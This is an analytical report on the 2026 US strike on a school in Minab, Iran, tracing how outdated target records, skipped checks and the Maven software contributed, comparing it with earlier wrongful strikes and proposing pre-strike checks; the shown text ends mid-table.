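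The deadline came from the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack, not from the software, but Maven made the demand achievable. A staff working by hand might have been able to prepare only a few hundred targets, and a school on a low-priority record might then not have been struck on the first day. This is the strongest form of the argument about speed, but it depends on a guess about what commanders would have done without Maven.

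A different explanation fits more of the facts, namely that no person or program had the job of confirming, shortly before the strike, what the building was. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintained the database, and Centcom chose targets from it. Palantir was not responsible for the data. Vetting was optional, and the civilian harm team was absent. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He may be right, but each person in the command could reasonably have thought the task was someone else's.

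CNN's findings complicate this explanation because they mean that some kind of check existed. The database flagged the intelligence as old, and a senior officer had to approve the target, so somebody was responsible and chose to go ahead. But the officer apparently did not have to look at the building or name someone who had. The explanation still holds in a narrower form, in that nobody had a duty to carry out the check before the strike, although someone had the power to waive it.

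That narrower version is the most convincing of the three, though under it the officers who went ahead and the people who set the deadline still bear plenty of blame. It depends heavily on CNN's three sources. If the sources are wrong about the warnings, the officers look much less culpable and the gap in the system looks larger.

### What evidence would settle it?

The Pentagon's logs could probably settle which explanation is right, since they should show who opened the Minab file in February, for how long, and which images they saw. If an analyst opened a recent image and still took the building for a naval one, that would support the account given by Semafor's sources. If a recheck was still in a queue when the target list closed, that would strengthen the argument about speed. If the file passed every required step without anyone having to open an image, the problem was that nobody had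 been assigned to check the images.

The logs should also show whether the database's warnings appeared in Maven. An officer who dismissed a warning about one building made a different mistake from an officer who approved a thousand targets without being shown any warnings. The contract would show whether the Pentagon had ever asked for a check on the age of records.

Knowing how many of the other first-day targets were wrong would also help. Many of the fixed targets must have come from the same low-priority queue. If investigators reviewed them all and found only one bad record, an individual mistake would be plausible, but finding twenty disused or converted buildings would suggest a fault in the procedure.

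The UN mission found that US forces relied on intelligence about a senior commander at the site. If that's correct, someone had linked the site to a particular person, perhaps recently, and an old target list would not fully explain the strike. The inquiry would then also have to explain how anyone could gather intelligence about a man at the site without noticing the children.

### Which check would have stopped the strike?

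Having someone look at a recent image of the building and say what it was would probably have been enough to catch the error. The December 2025 image was less than three months old and showed dozens of children. Even without them, the pitch, the painted walls and the separate entrance would have been reason to ask questions, which a web search could have answered in minutes. Albergotti describes the changes in the images as subtle, and a tired reviewer with a thousand files might have missed them, but would at least have been looking at the right image.

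The 2019 note might also have worked if it had reached the database, because the person who wrote it had already spotted the changes. A warning about the file's age would probably not have been enough, since the commanders had one and went ahead, according to CNN. An officer who reads that intelligence is ten years old learns only that it may be wrong, and on the eve of a war he could have seen the same warning on many other targets.

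Bloomberg reported that it is unclear whether a civilian harm review would have raised questions about the site. Such reviews include mapping the civilian surroundings and estimating how many civilians are present, so a competent one would have had a fair chance of finding a school with photographs on its own website. Wes Bryant, a former specialist in the programme, believes Centcom gave up what could have been months of preventive work. He lost his job in the cuts, so he is not neutral, but his argument about time is good. Ten people could have covered many fixed sites over several months, while the one person left could not have covered a thousand targets in the last days before the war, even if asked.

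### The unpublished Pentagon report

The Pentagon's full investigation began in March. In June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described it as in its final stages. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A related intelligence review ran late, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. CNN judged that, given the gaps in the database, the military would probably have benefited from a more thorough analysis of the strike. By autumn, officials were telling Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for several months.

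In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth a week earlier to demand answers, and both chambers were working on bills that would force the report's release.

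The Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, so from January they will be able to open their own investigations. The Times of Israel's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure* reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, promised "vigorous oversight" of the Pentagon. By early December there was still no news that the Pentagon had released the Minab report.

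The Army handled its investigation of another strike from the same week of the war differently. An Iranian drone killed six US reservists in Kuwait on 1 March, and in mid-November a general briefed some of the families on the findings in person, in one case for about three hours. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted document of nearly 400 pages, which the Army has not made public either. Some relatives left frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability.

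## Did the same failures happen before AI was used in targeting?

US forces had attacked the wrong target many times before they used machine learning to prepare strikes. Official inquiries into four such cases are detailed enough to show which check failed. In two of them, the strikes on an embassy and a hospital, people did nearly all the work of finding the target. The other two involved air defence crews who relied on computers that followed fixed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data.

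### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The target folder described the building as the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that supported the Yugoslav military. The agency was a lawful target and the planners had its correct street address, but they needed coordinates for the strike.

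CIA director George Tenet explained to Congress how the agency got the target coordinates, in testimony published as the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). An intelligence officer had three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, but none showed the headquarters. The officer estimated its position with techniques soldiers learn for land navigation, drawing lines from known points and seeing where they crossed. The result is only approximate, and Tenet said nobody should use these techniques for bombing. The estimate fell on the embassy, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

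The embassy had moved there in 1996, but every US database that listed it still placed it about four miles away, so when staff searched for protected sites near the target, they found none. American officials had visited the new embassy several times, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody had entered the address in the databases. Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue "targets not non-targets".

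The reviews failed because they all relied on the officer's estimate. The CIA discussed the target at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The folder contained no warning, so reviewers at the US military's European headquarters and the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had put into the database, a process Tenet called circular. The CIA also had little practice at picking targets. This was the only one it picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999).

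One intelligence officer came across the nomination by chance and remembered that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May he phoned the task force in Naples, not knowing that the building was on the target list. He found evidence that he was right, but left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the strike was planned for that night. By the time he got through to Naples, the aircraft was on its way, and the people there understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target.

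Tenet announced faster procedures for critical database updates and said US agencies would report whenever an embassy moved. He said that in future wars the United States would ask other governments where their facilities were. At the same hearing, Deputy Defence Secretary Hamre called the no-strike system inadequate because nobody kept its databases up to date (Hamre, 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*). He suggested that target folders could state how analysts had located each target, with a higher standard for city office buildings than for targets such as oil refineries.

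Just Security cites the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a case of reliance on an outdated map. George Tenet, then the CIA director, thought critics made too much of the map. He was probably right, although he had an interest in saying so. A better map might have exposed the mistake, but so might a correct database entry or a question about how the officer had located the target.

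### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 attack plane fired on a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The intended target was an Afghan intelligence compound about 400 metres away, which the Taliban supposedly held.

US ground troops gave the crew the right coordinates, but the plane had moved to avoid a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less precise, and the coordinates appeared to mark an empty field. According to Hickman's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the US military's inquiry, the crew looked for a building nearby and found the hospital. A controller on the ground, who couldn't see the hospital, confirmed it as the target within 15 seconds. Once the plane was overhead, the same coordinates led the crew to the right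 compound. They now had two possible targets, so they asked for a description. The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate, which seemed to fit the hospital, so the crew went back to targeting it.

The aircrew fired 211 rounds over half an hour. Hickman counted 30 dead, but U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* notes that MSF later reported 42.

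The hospital had been on the no-strike list for almost a year. MSF had also sent its coordinates to US commands, and at least 35 people had received them by email. Yet the military's planning process didn't require anyone to consult the list. Before take-off, staff at the air headquarters emailed the hospital's location to an officer on the gunship, but the email didn't arrive and nobody checked. The plane's communications then failed. The crew had also taken off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing. Central Command says the crew lacked ready access to the list, while Hickman says they should have contacted headquarters to get it.

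Having the list on board would have helped only if the crew had compared it with the building they were aiming at. If they had checked the ground troops' coordinates against the list, they would probably have found no problem, because those coordinates were for the other compound. For more than an hour, only the crew knew the position of the building they were watching. They sent the position to headquarters one minute before they opened fire, and nobody there plotted it on a map.

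Two headquarters added the no-strike list to their planning process before the end of October. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) says staff also verified the coordinates of similar facilities in Afghanistan and aircraft now carry the list from take-off. More than 9,000 people received extra training. Commanders punished those responsible with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but sent nobody to trial.

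### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian speedboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them, but people decided what each aircraft was and whether to fire.

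The F-14 label came from a military identification signal that an operator matched to the airliner soon after it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The operator had pointed the receiver at the airport, and the receiver didn't follow the airliner automatically, so the signal probably came from a fighter on the ground.

The belief that the plane was diving may have come from a reused track number. According to *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), the captain asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474. By then the system had matched the airliner to another ship's track for it, number 4131, and given 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. The crew replied that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The airliner was climbing and sending a civilian signal.

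The inquiry's senior reviewers did not blame the Aegis system. In letters attached to Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and collected accurate data. He held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the fight at sea and letting an airliner fly into it. Among the crew's errors, he called the false altitude reports "by far the most puzzling mistake". General George Crist, the head of Central Command, attributed them to stress. One officer kept calling out that the plane was descending, although Crist said the officer's screen would have shown it climbing. Convinced that the plane was an F-14, the officer may have disregarded data that didn't fit.

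The reused number explains the wrong answer to the captain well, but it's less clear that it explains all the false reports. Crowe's statement about the design doesn't rule out this explanation, because a system that reassigns a number while people are still using it may be working as specified.

The simplest missing check was to look at the plane's altitude on a screen. The Vincennes captain's main adviser on air threats had a screen in front of him but relied on what others told him. The captain of the frigate Sides had correctly concluded that the plane was an airliner, but he didn't tell anyone because he assumed that Vincennes had better information.

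Crowe argued that none of these errors was critical, because without the F-14 label the crew would still have treated the plane as "unidentified assumed hostile". He wasn't a neutral judge, since he had initially told the public that the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. If he was right, the crew's starting assumption of hostility was a bigger problem than the misread screen. Crist promised to correct guidance under which crews labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe recommended clearer displays and suggested studying whether the ship's large screens could show if an aircraft was climbing or descending.

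### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the plane for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Another Patriot killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004).

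The Patriot system classified radar tracks automatically, and its operators decided whether to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says the software considered factors including speed, altitude and angle of descent. Its criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a friendly jet could meet them. The operators saw a symbol indicating that a missile was coming straight at them. FlightGlobal, citing a separate report by US Central Command, says they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had less than a minute to decide.

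An identification signal from the Tornado should have corrected the mistake. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected the plane's identification equipment had lost power, though it seemed to the crew to be working. The battery was also missing one set of identification codes, perhaps because it had no voice or data link to its headquarters. Missiles don't send identification signals, so the lack of one from the Tornado was consistent with the wrong label.

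Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. A copy of the ministry's summary on a pilots' forum, *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, is more critical. The inquiry found that the rules of engagement weren't robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. It also noted that Patriot crews learned to fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the inquiry found, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado.

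The problem remained unsolved when the inquiry reported in 2004. A senior Royal Air Force source told FlightGlobal that unreliable identification between Patriots and allied aircraft was still a "chink in our armour".

### How do the four cases compare?

| Case | Missing or failed check | Who had the right information | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Asking how the officer had located the building | US officials who had visited the embassy | Officials promised faster updates and reports of embassy moves |
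| Kunduz, 2015 | Comparing the building under observation with the no-strike list | Staff with access to the list, and at least 35 email recipients | Planners had to use the list, and aircraft carried it |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Reading the plane's altitude before firing | Anyone who read the right track on the ship's screens, and the captain of the Sides | Crist promised new guidance, and Crowe recommended better displays |
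| Tornado, 2003 | Identifying the plane another way when it sent no signal | Apparently nobody at the battery | Identification was still unreliable in 2004 |

The Belgrade and Kunduz strikes hit the wrong place, while the airliner and the Tornado were misidentified. None of the four was quite like Minab, where the coordinates were right but the building's function had changed. In Belgrade, the outdated entry was for the embassy, and staff needed a current one to catch a new mistake in locating the target. At Minab, the outdated entry described the target itself, so asking how the building had been located would not have revealed the error.

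### Does AI change nothing, then?

People who say that AI changes nothing have a good argument about the causes. In every earlier incident except the Tornado, someone on the American side had the right information, but it didn't reach the person making the decision. Much the same happened with the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school. Repeated reviews gave little protection because the reviewers often relied on the same source. The three CIA meetings and the later military reviews in 1999 added almost nothing to one officer's estimate, and on the Vincennes the captain trusted an adviser who trusted the men reporting to him.

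A third recurring mistake is to take a failed check as evidence that the target can be attacked. Staff found no embassy near the target in Belgrade, and the Patriot crew got no reply from the Tornado. On the Vincennes, a sailor looked for the airliner in the flight schedule but missed it, according to Cox, partly because the room was dark and the plane was late.

According to Just Security, software like Maven may have given an old label "a false aura of analytical confidence". Software could well do that, but so can a paper folder. Tenet said that after the CIA's meetings the first mistake "took on the mantle of fact".

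The biggest difference is the number of targets. NATO attacked just over 900 in 78 days, or about 12 a day, and Hamre said that the embassy was the only one misidentified while staff were preparing targets. If planners in the Iran war had made such errors at the same rate, they would have made about one among the 1,000 targets of the first day and 14 among the 13,000 of the whole campaign. This is only a rough illustration, because the rate is based on one case and leaves out three targets that Hamre said were misidentified in other ways, as well as 14 incidents of unintended damage that nobody had yet explained. Still, software that lets people attack more targets can lead to more wrongful strikes even if nobody becomes less careful.

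Faster targeting also leaves less time for someone to catch an error by chance. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had several days to act because the CIA had begun work on it weeks earlier, and he nearly stopped the strike. If staff prepare a target in minutes and strike it the next day, someone who happens to know the building is unlikely to hear about it in time. Speed matters less for old records like the one for Minab, which people could have corrected at any point over several years.

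Software can also repeat one mistake many times. The officer in 1999 put one building in the wrong place, whereas the Patriot's broad criteria could cause it to classify any aircraft with a similar flight path as a missile. If a program ranks targets without accounting for the age of the evidence, it will make that mistake for every record in the database. However, engineers can fix a rule once for everyone, which is much easier than retraining thousands of officers.

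AI targeting probably repeats old kinds of error rather than introducing a new one, but it makes those errors more frequent and harder to catch by chance. That is a good reason to require checks that commanders could once partly justify skipping.

### Which remedies lasted?

The no-strike list seems to have improved the most. In 1999 the databases had the wrong location for the embassy in Belgrade, but by 2015 the list had the correct location for the Kunduz hospital. Hickman describes a team that maintained the list and a Central Command policy of nominating protected sites for it when staff found them while developing targets. It isn't clear how much of this was a response to the Belgrade strike, and one correct entry is little evidence that the rest of the list was accurate. The military made the list easier to use after Kunduz, though the public evidence for that dates from within a year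 of the attack.

The promise to keep target records current seems to have lasted less well. Tenet told Congress that database work was "often the first activity curtailed when resources are tight" and that leaders paid it little attention. The former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spoke out after Minab made a similar complaint 27 years later. A list or a rule can last for years with little effort, but somebody has to update records every week, and that work is easy to put off because delays usually have no consequences.

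Most of the specific remedies from 1999 would not have caught the Minab error. The reporting rule covered embassies, not schools. The United States was very unlikely to ask Iran to check the target list before a surprise attack. Hamre's note on how analysts had located a building would have been accurate, but it would not have helped unless the Pentagon had extended it to cover how they knew what the building was for, and since when.

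The faster update procedure might have helped if the analyst's 2019 note had reached the people who run the database. If the military had kept the broader promise to give current databases a higher priority, staff should have caught the error, because they had about ten years to correct the record.

Tenet warned Congress that it was impossible to keep databases current for cities around the globe. That reasonably excuses not knowing where an embassy has moved, since it could be anywhere in the city, but it is a poor excuse for Minab. Planners there only needed to recheck the buildings they were about to bomb, not map every school in Iran.

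## How does an out-of-date record reach the strike decision?

Take an invented record. In June 2018 a satellite photographed a walled yard on the edge of a town, with army lorries at the gate and crates stacked under a roof. An analyst concluded that it was an army supply depot and entered it in a database. The army moved out in 2021, and a year later the health ministry opened a clinic in the main building. In May 2025 a clerk corrected the spelling of the town's name. When a command starts to prepare strikes in June 2025, the record looks like this:

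| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Army supply depot |
| Coordinates | Centre of the main building, accurate to three metres |
| Observation date | June 2018 |
| Edit date | May 2025 |
| Sources | One satellite image |
| Confidence | High |

The full record shows that the only picture is seven years old, which is a good reason to look again, but the commander will probably never read the full record. Software copies it from the database (ingestion), combines it with other reports (fusion), ranks it against other targets and draws it on a map. Each step can remove a reason for doubt.

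### Two dates become one

The targeting software takes in records from many databases, which store dates in different ways. To make the records consistent, the engineers give each one a single date, called "last updated". They fill it with the edit date, which every database has because a program needs it to tell which of two copies is newer. The observation date stays in the original database. A planner who opens the copy can see that someone updated the record last month, but not that the update was a spelling correction and that nobody had checked the yard for seven years.

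The confidence rating has a similar problem. "High" was a fair judgement in 2018, but the rating has no date of its own, so the software copies it unchanged every year.

How much the lost date matters depends on how often sites change function. If they change at a constant rate *r* a year, the chance that a site has kept its function for *t* years is e^(−rt), and the chance that a record *t* years old is wrong is 1 − e^(−rt). At a rate of 1 percent a year, about 68 of every 1,000 seven-year-old records would be wrong. If the software used last month's edit date instead, its estimate would be fewer than one in 1,000.

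The 1 percent is only an illustration. The table gives the expected number of wrong records per 1,000 at three rates:

| Time since observation | 0.5% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 years | 25 | 49 | 139 |
| 7 years | 34 | 68 | 189 |
| 10 years | 49 | 95 | 259 |
| 20 years | 95 | 181 | 451 |

At any of these rates, software that treats a seven-year-old observation as a month old underestimates the errors by a factor of roughly 80. The model also oversimplifies by assuming that every record was right at the start and that all sites change equally often, whereas a large naval base may go unchanged for 50 years and a rented warehouse may change hands every five. Nor does every changed site become civilian. The depot could have become a barracks or stood empty. If one changed site in four became civilian (another invented figure), 17 of the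 68 would be places like the clinic.

Ingestion can lose evidence as well as dates. Suppose that in 2023 an analyst looking for something else noticed ambulances in the yard and typed "possible clinic" into her agency's image software. The targeting software takes no data from that program, so her note never reaches the planner, just as a U.S. analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school never reached the main database. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), at least two systems analysts use to comment on imagery have historically had no link to the authoritative targeting database, and the problem continues.

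A link alone might not be enough. Newswav reports that each US target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, under which agencies and commands maintain the intelligence about it. If the analyst's note gives only a street name, a program that matches reports by number will not attach the note to the depot.

### One source becomes three

Fusion is supposed to make a record more reliable by combining everything known about a place. For the depot, the software finds three items: the database record, a map of military sites and a regional intelligence summary. All three describe the yard as a supply depot. But the map's description came from the database and the summary's came from the map, so all three depend on the same satellite image.

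If the software counts one satellite report several times as independent evidence, it will overstate the odds that the yard is a depot. Suppose those odds are 4 to 1, or 80 percent, before anyone reads the report. The report has a likelihood ratio of 5, meaning an analyst would be five times as likely to write it about a real depot as about some other site. Counting it once raises the odds to 20 to 1, or 95 percent. Counting it three times multiplies the odds by 5 three times, raising them to 500 to 1, or 99.8 percent. The apparent chance of error falls from about 1 in 21 to 1 in 501 without any new evidence.

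The correct multiplier for the second and third items is how much more likely they are, *given the first report*, if the yard is a depot than if it isn't. People who copy a database will write "depot" whether or not it's true, so the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 95 percent.

Even the 95 percent figure describes the yard as it was in 2018. At a change rate of 1 percent a year, a site that was certainly a depot in 2018 has a 93 percent chance of still being one, and more old sources cannot raise that chance. Multiplying the two figures gives about an 89 percent chance that the yard is still a depot, ignoring the small chance that it was something else in 2018 and became a depot later. The chance of error is therefore about 11 percent, more than 50 times what the software calculates.

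New data can mislead in the same way. An image-recognition model may detect a large flat-roofed building, a loading bay and a walled yard in a photograph from last week, all of which match the record because the clinic moved into the depot's building. These features are equally likely to appear whether the building houses a clinic or a depot, so the match is not evidence for either, however recent the photograph.

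Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Maven as finding potential targets by cross-referencing open sources with classified ones, such as the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). This can catch errors when the sources are independent. Nothing reported about Minab shows that the software counted a source twice there, and people make the same mistake without software, as reviewers at the US military's European headquarters did before the Belgrade bombing. But software makes the mistake harder to notice. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that an interface that combines many models hides the underlying layers of computation, so operators struggle to find out where the data came from. If an officer asks a chatbot how strong the evidence for the depot is, it may truthfully answer that three documents agree, even if all three rely on the same source.

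### The ranking and the map

The ranking program gives the depot 80 points out of 100 for its importance to the enemy's supplies, and gives 75 to a fuel store that a drone filmed yesterday. The depot ranks higher because the program has no field for uncertainty. If the program multiplied each score by the chance that the target is what the record describes, the depot would drop to about 71 points and the fuel store would stay close to 75.

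That would be better but still a poor way to handle the problem. A headquarters with a score of 100 and the same doubt would keep 89 points and go to the top of the list. The multiplication also counts an attack on a clinic as no worse than a missile wasted on an empty field.

On the commander's map, the depot then appears as a red symbol identical to the one for the fuel store. Designers leave out reservations about individual targets because a map that showed every one for 1,000 targets would be unreadable. A careful officer who clicks on the symbol for more detail will see that the record was last updated in May 2025, has three sources and carries a high confidence rating, which will make him more confident in a wrong target.

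The Minab case doesn't fit this story neatly, because CNN's sources described warnings. One source said, "It was obviously old info" (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). So at least one system tracked the age of the intelligence, though Maven may not have shown it. The loss of the separate note is the one that Minab most clearly shares with the depot.

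### MIDB, the database behind US targets

The US keeps its target records mainly in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency runs. The Los Angeles Times reports that the database dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to type in updates. A non-public Pentagon targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still describes the MIDB as the authoritative source for all target lists and no-strike lists. The same document says that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for the many systems that targeting staff use.

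Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had examined the database six years earlier. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) called it "unable to meet current needs". MIDB could not store all the information forces needed, and could not use machine learning or automation. It also did not include publicly available information, which would include a school's website. Yet hundreds of planning, intelligence and operations systems drew on MIDB.

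According to GAO, existing policies let only certain defence organisations create or update the database's records in each subject area. GAO calls these organisations "producers", and they include the combatant commands. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose analysts study satellite images, is among the "contributors", which supply source material. A person who spots a clinic in a photograph may therefore have to persuade someone in another organisation to correct the record. This may be why the 2019 note went no further, though the press accounts don't name the analyst's agency.

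A careless change to a target record can also kill people, which is a good reason to restrict editing. When the DIA planned to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update records in MIDB's successor, GAO warned that it was unclear how the DIA would check all those changes in time.

Because staff update the records manually, they tend to catch up only when a war looks likely. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that in the mid-2010s some of the data on Syria, until then a low priority, turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. Some staff worked double shifts and weekends to correct it. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the agencies began to update several thousand outdated targets there, using new satellite images and other intelligence. Updating the critical information took more than a year.

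Checking the target records for Iran would have been a bigger job. The former DIA analyst whose testimony Woodcock and Dorsey describe said Iran had hundreds of thousands of potential targets. He alleged that staff had fully developed only a small fraction of them and updated even those far more slowly than the rules required. If the North Korean effort is a guide, a command that starts checking a few weeks before a war can't finish several thousand records, let alone all of them.

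### Why is the replacement late?

The DIA began developing MIDB's successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), in 2018. Robert Ashley, then the agency's director, wanted a first usable version within three years and preferably two, according to the trade publication Inside Defense. In 2019 the agency planned to start building in the next fiscal year. Route Fifty's *DIA preps for next-gen data environment* (2019) describes a cloud-based system that would automate much of the manual work. The DIA released the first of five modules, a basic one for infrastructure, in May 2020, but GAO still classed MARS as an "experimental research demonstration" that November. MARS became a major programme a month later, according to the analysis site OODA Loop.

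Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* reports that the head of the programme, Katherine Bukolt, later said MARS was on track for full capability in early 2026 and that MIDB would then shut down. But the April 2026 doctrine describes both systems as in use, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the full move to MARS is years behind schedule. Bukolt was presumably measuring progress against a later timetable than Ashley's.

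GAO can't settle why. Pandemic restrictions kept its auditors from analysing classified data on cost and schedule, so their report lists risks to the programme, not causes of a delay that mostly came later. These seem the most relevant:

- MARS had to work with hundreds of other systems, and some of those would take a long time to modify. An early Joint Staff estimate put the cost of modernising just three targeting systems at $155 million, though officials said this went beyond what was necessary to reach the existing data.
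- No single data model could handle text, audio, images and signals together, and private industry had little experience with the mixed kind that MARS needed.
- The technology for automatic data entry was immature, and pilot projects had mixed results.
- Agencies disagreed about data standards, and some classification rules that limited sharing were outside the DIA's control.

The connections look like the most likely cause, though this is not documented. Each connection has to be tested before hundreds of applications can rely on the new database, and OODA Loop adds that none of the contractors had built anything like it before.

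GAO's only recommendation was for a better plan to involve the future users. The DIA issued such a plan in June 2021, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. That status does not mean that the agency delivered the database.

GAO found that the DIA planned only limited software enhancements for MIDB during the changeover and did not plan to fund significant upgrades. That made sense for a database with two or three years left, but because MARS was delayed, commands kept depending on software that the DIA had chosen not to modernise.

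MARS might have caught the invented clinic. GAO reports that its modules were supposed to detect anomalies, and that users had asked to see patterns of activity at a facility over time. Patients arriving every morning would look different from lorries delivering crates. But moving old observations to a new database doesn't update them. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, a Straight Arrow News article relaying CNN's reporting, traces the older intelligence on Iran to MARS as well as MIDB. The transfer could even make the problem worse if it gave each record a new edit date.

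### Is bad data an intelligence problem or a design problem?

After the Minab strike, *The Washington Post* reported, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Palantir's denial of responsibility for the underlying data relies on the same distinction between faulty data and faulty software. On this view, the agencies supplied a bad record and the software processed it correctly, so the agencies need fixing.

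There are good reasons to focus on keeping the records up to date. If nobody has noticed the clinic, no program can show that it is there. Correcting one entry in MIDB also helps every connected system, and takes less work than changing hundreds of programs to handle uncertain data. The agencies were short of staff. According to The Decoder, Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

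For the invented depot, the argument holds from 2021, when the army left, until 2023, when the analyst saw the ambulances. After that, someone in the government knew, but the planner didn't find out because two programs weren't linked. The targeting software, not the intelligence, caused the other losses. It dropped the observation date, which was correct and in the record, counted one image as three sources, and ranked the result without any allowance for doubt. A better-staffed agency might have prevented the strike by reviewing the record sooner, but it could not have stopped the software from discarding what the agency already knew.

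Even with good maintenance, some records would be wrong. Suppose the DIA had rechecked every site once every five years, the longest interval allowed by the rule the former analyst described. The records would be between zero and five years old, and at an annual change rate of 1 percent, about 25 in 1,000 would be wrong. A yearly check would still leave about five. Engineers who build targeting software can therefore predict that some of its inputs will be wrong, even if they can't know which ones. Designers of payment cards faced the same problem with mistyped numbers and added a check digit to help detect them.

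A wrong record does no harm until someone acts on it, and Woodcock and Dorsey argue that targeting software turns such errors into strikes faster than people can question them. They cite reports of about 5,000 targets attacked in the first 96 hours of the war, or 52 an hour. Defense One goes further and infers from the strike itself that targets were being selected faster than they could be verified. One strike can't prove that, especially when the record had been wrong for about a decade, but it is hard to see how anyone could properly examine 52 old records an hour without preparation.

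The Pentagon's investigators don't seem to accept a strict division either. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, lists outdated intelligence and overreliance on AI tools as separate factors. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, bad data is an even weaker excuse, because the system let officers proceed without rechecking the site.

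## Which checks should a targeting system carry out before a strike?

US doctrine divides its checks among vetting, validation and the last hours before an attack, and commanders may skip some of them. The law and the errors at Minab, Belgrade and Kunduz suggest a fuller list of nine checks, some of which software can do and some of which require a person. The targeting system should store the result of every check, and no target should move forward if a result is missing.

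| Check | Question | Data needed | Passes if | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source and authenticity | Where did the evidence come from, and is it genuine? | Origin and handling of each image, intercept or report | Staff can trace each item to a known source | Set the item aside, and hold the target if nothing else supports it |
| 2. Location | Is the aimpoint on the building that the evidence describes? | Coordinates, margin of error, method used, building outlines | The whole margin of error lies inside the right outline | Locate the building again by another method |
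| 3. Identity and function | What is the building for? | Signs of use, such as vehicles, deliveries and people | At least one sign would be unlikely at a civilian building | Presume that it is civilian and return the record to analysts |
| 4. Currency | When did anyone last see that use? | Observation date | The date is within the limit for that type of site | Get a new observation |
| 5. Independent confirmation | Does a separate source agree? | The origin of every source | Two sources with no common origin agree | Hold the target and collect more evidence |
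| 6. No-strike lists and open sources | Does anyone list the place as protected or civilian? | No-strike lists, maps, business listings, websites | A recent search of the area finds no conflict | A person resolves the conflict |
| 7. Civilian presence | Who will be there at the time of the strike? | Recent images, opening hours, patterns of movement | Expected harm is lawful and within the commander's limit | Change the time or weapon, or drop the target |
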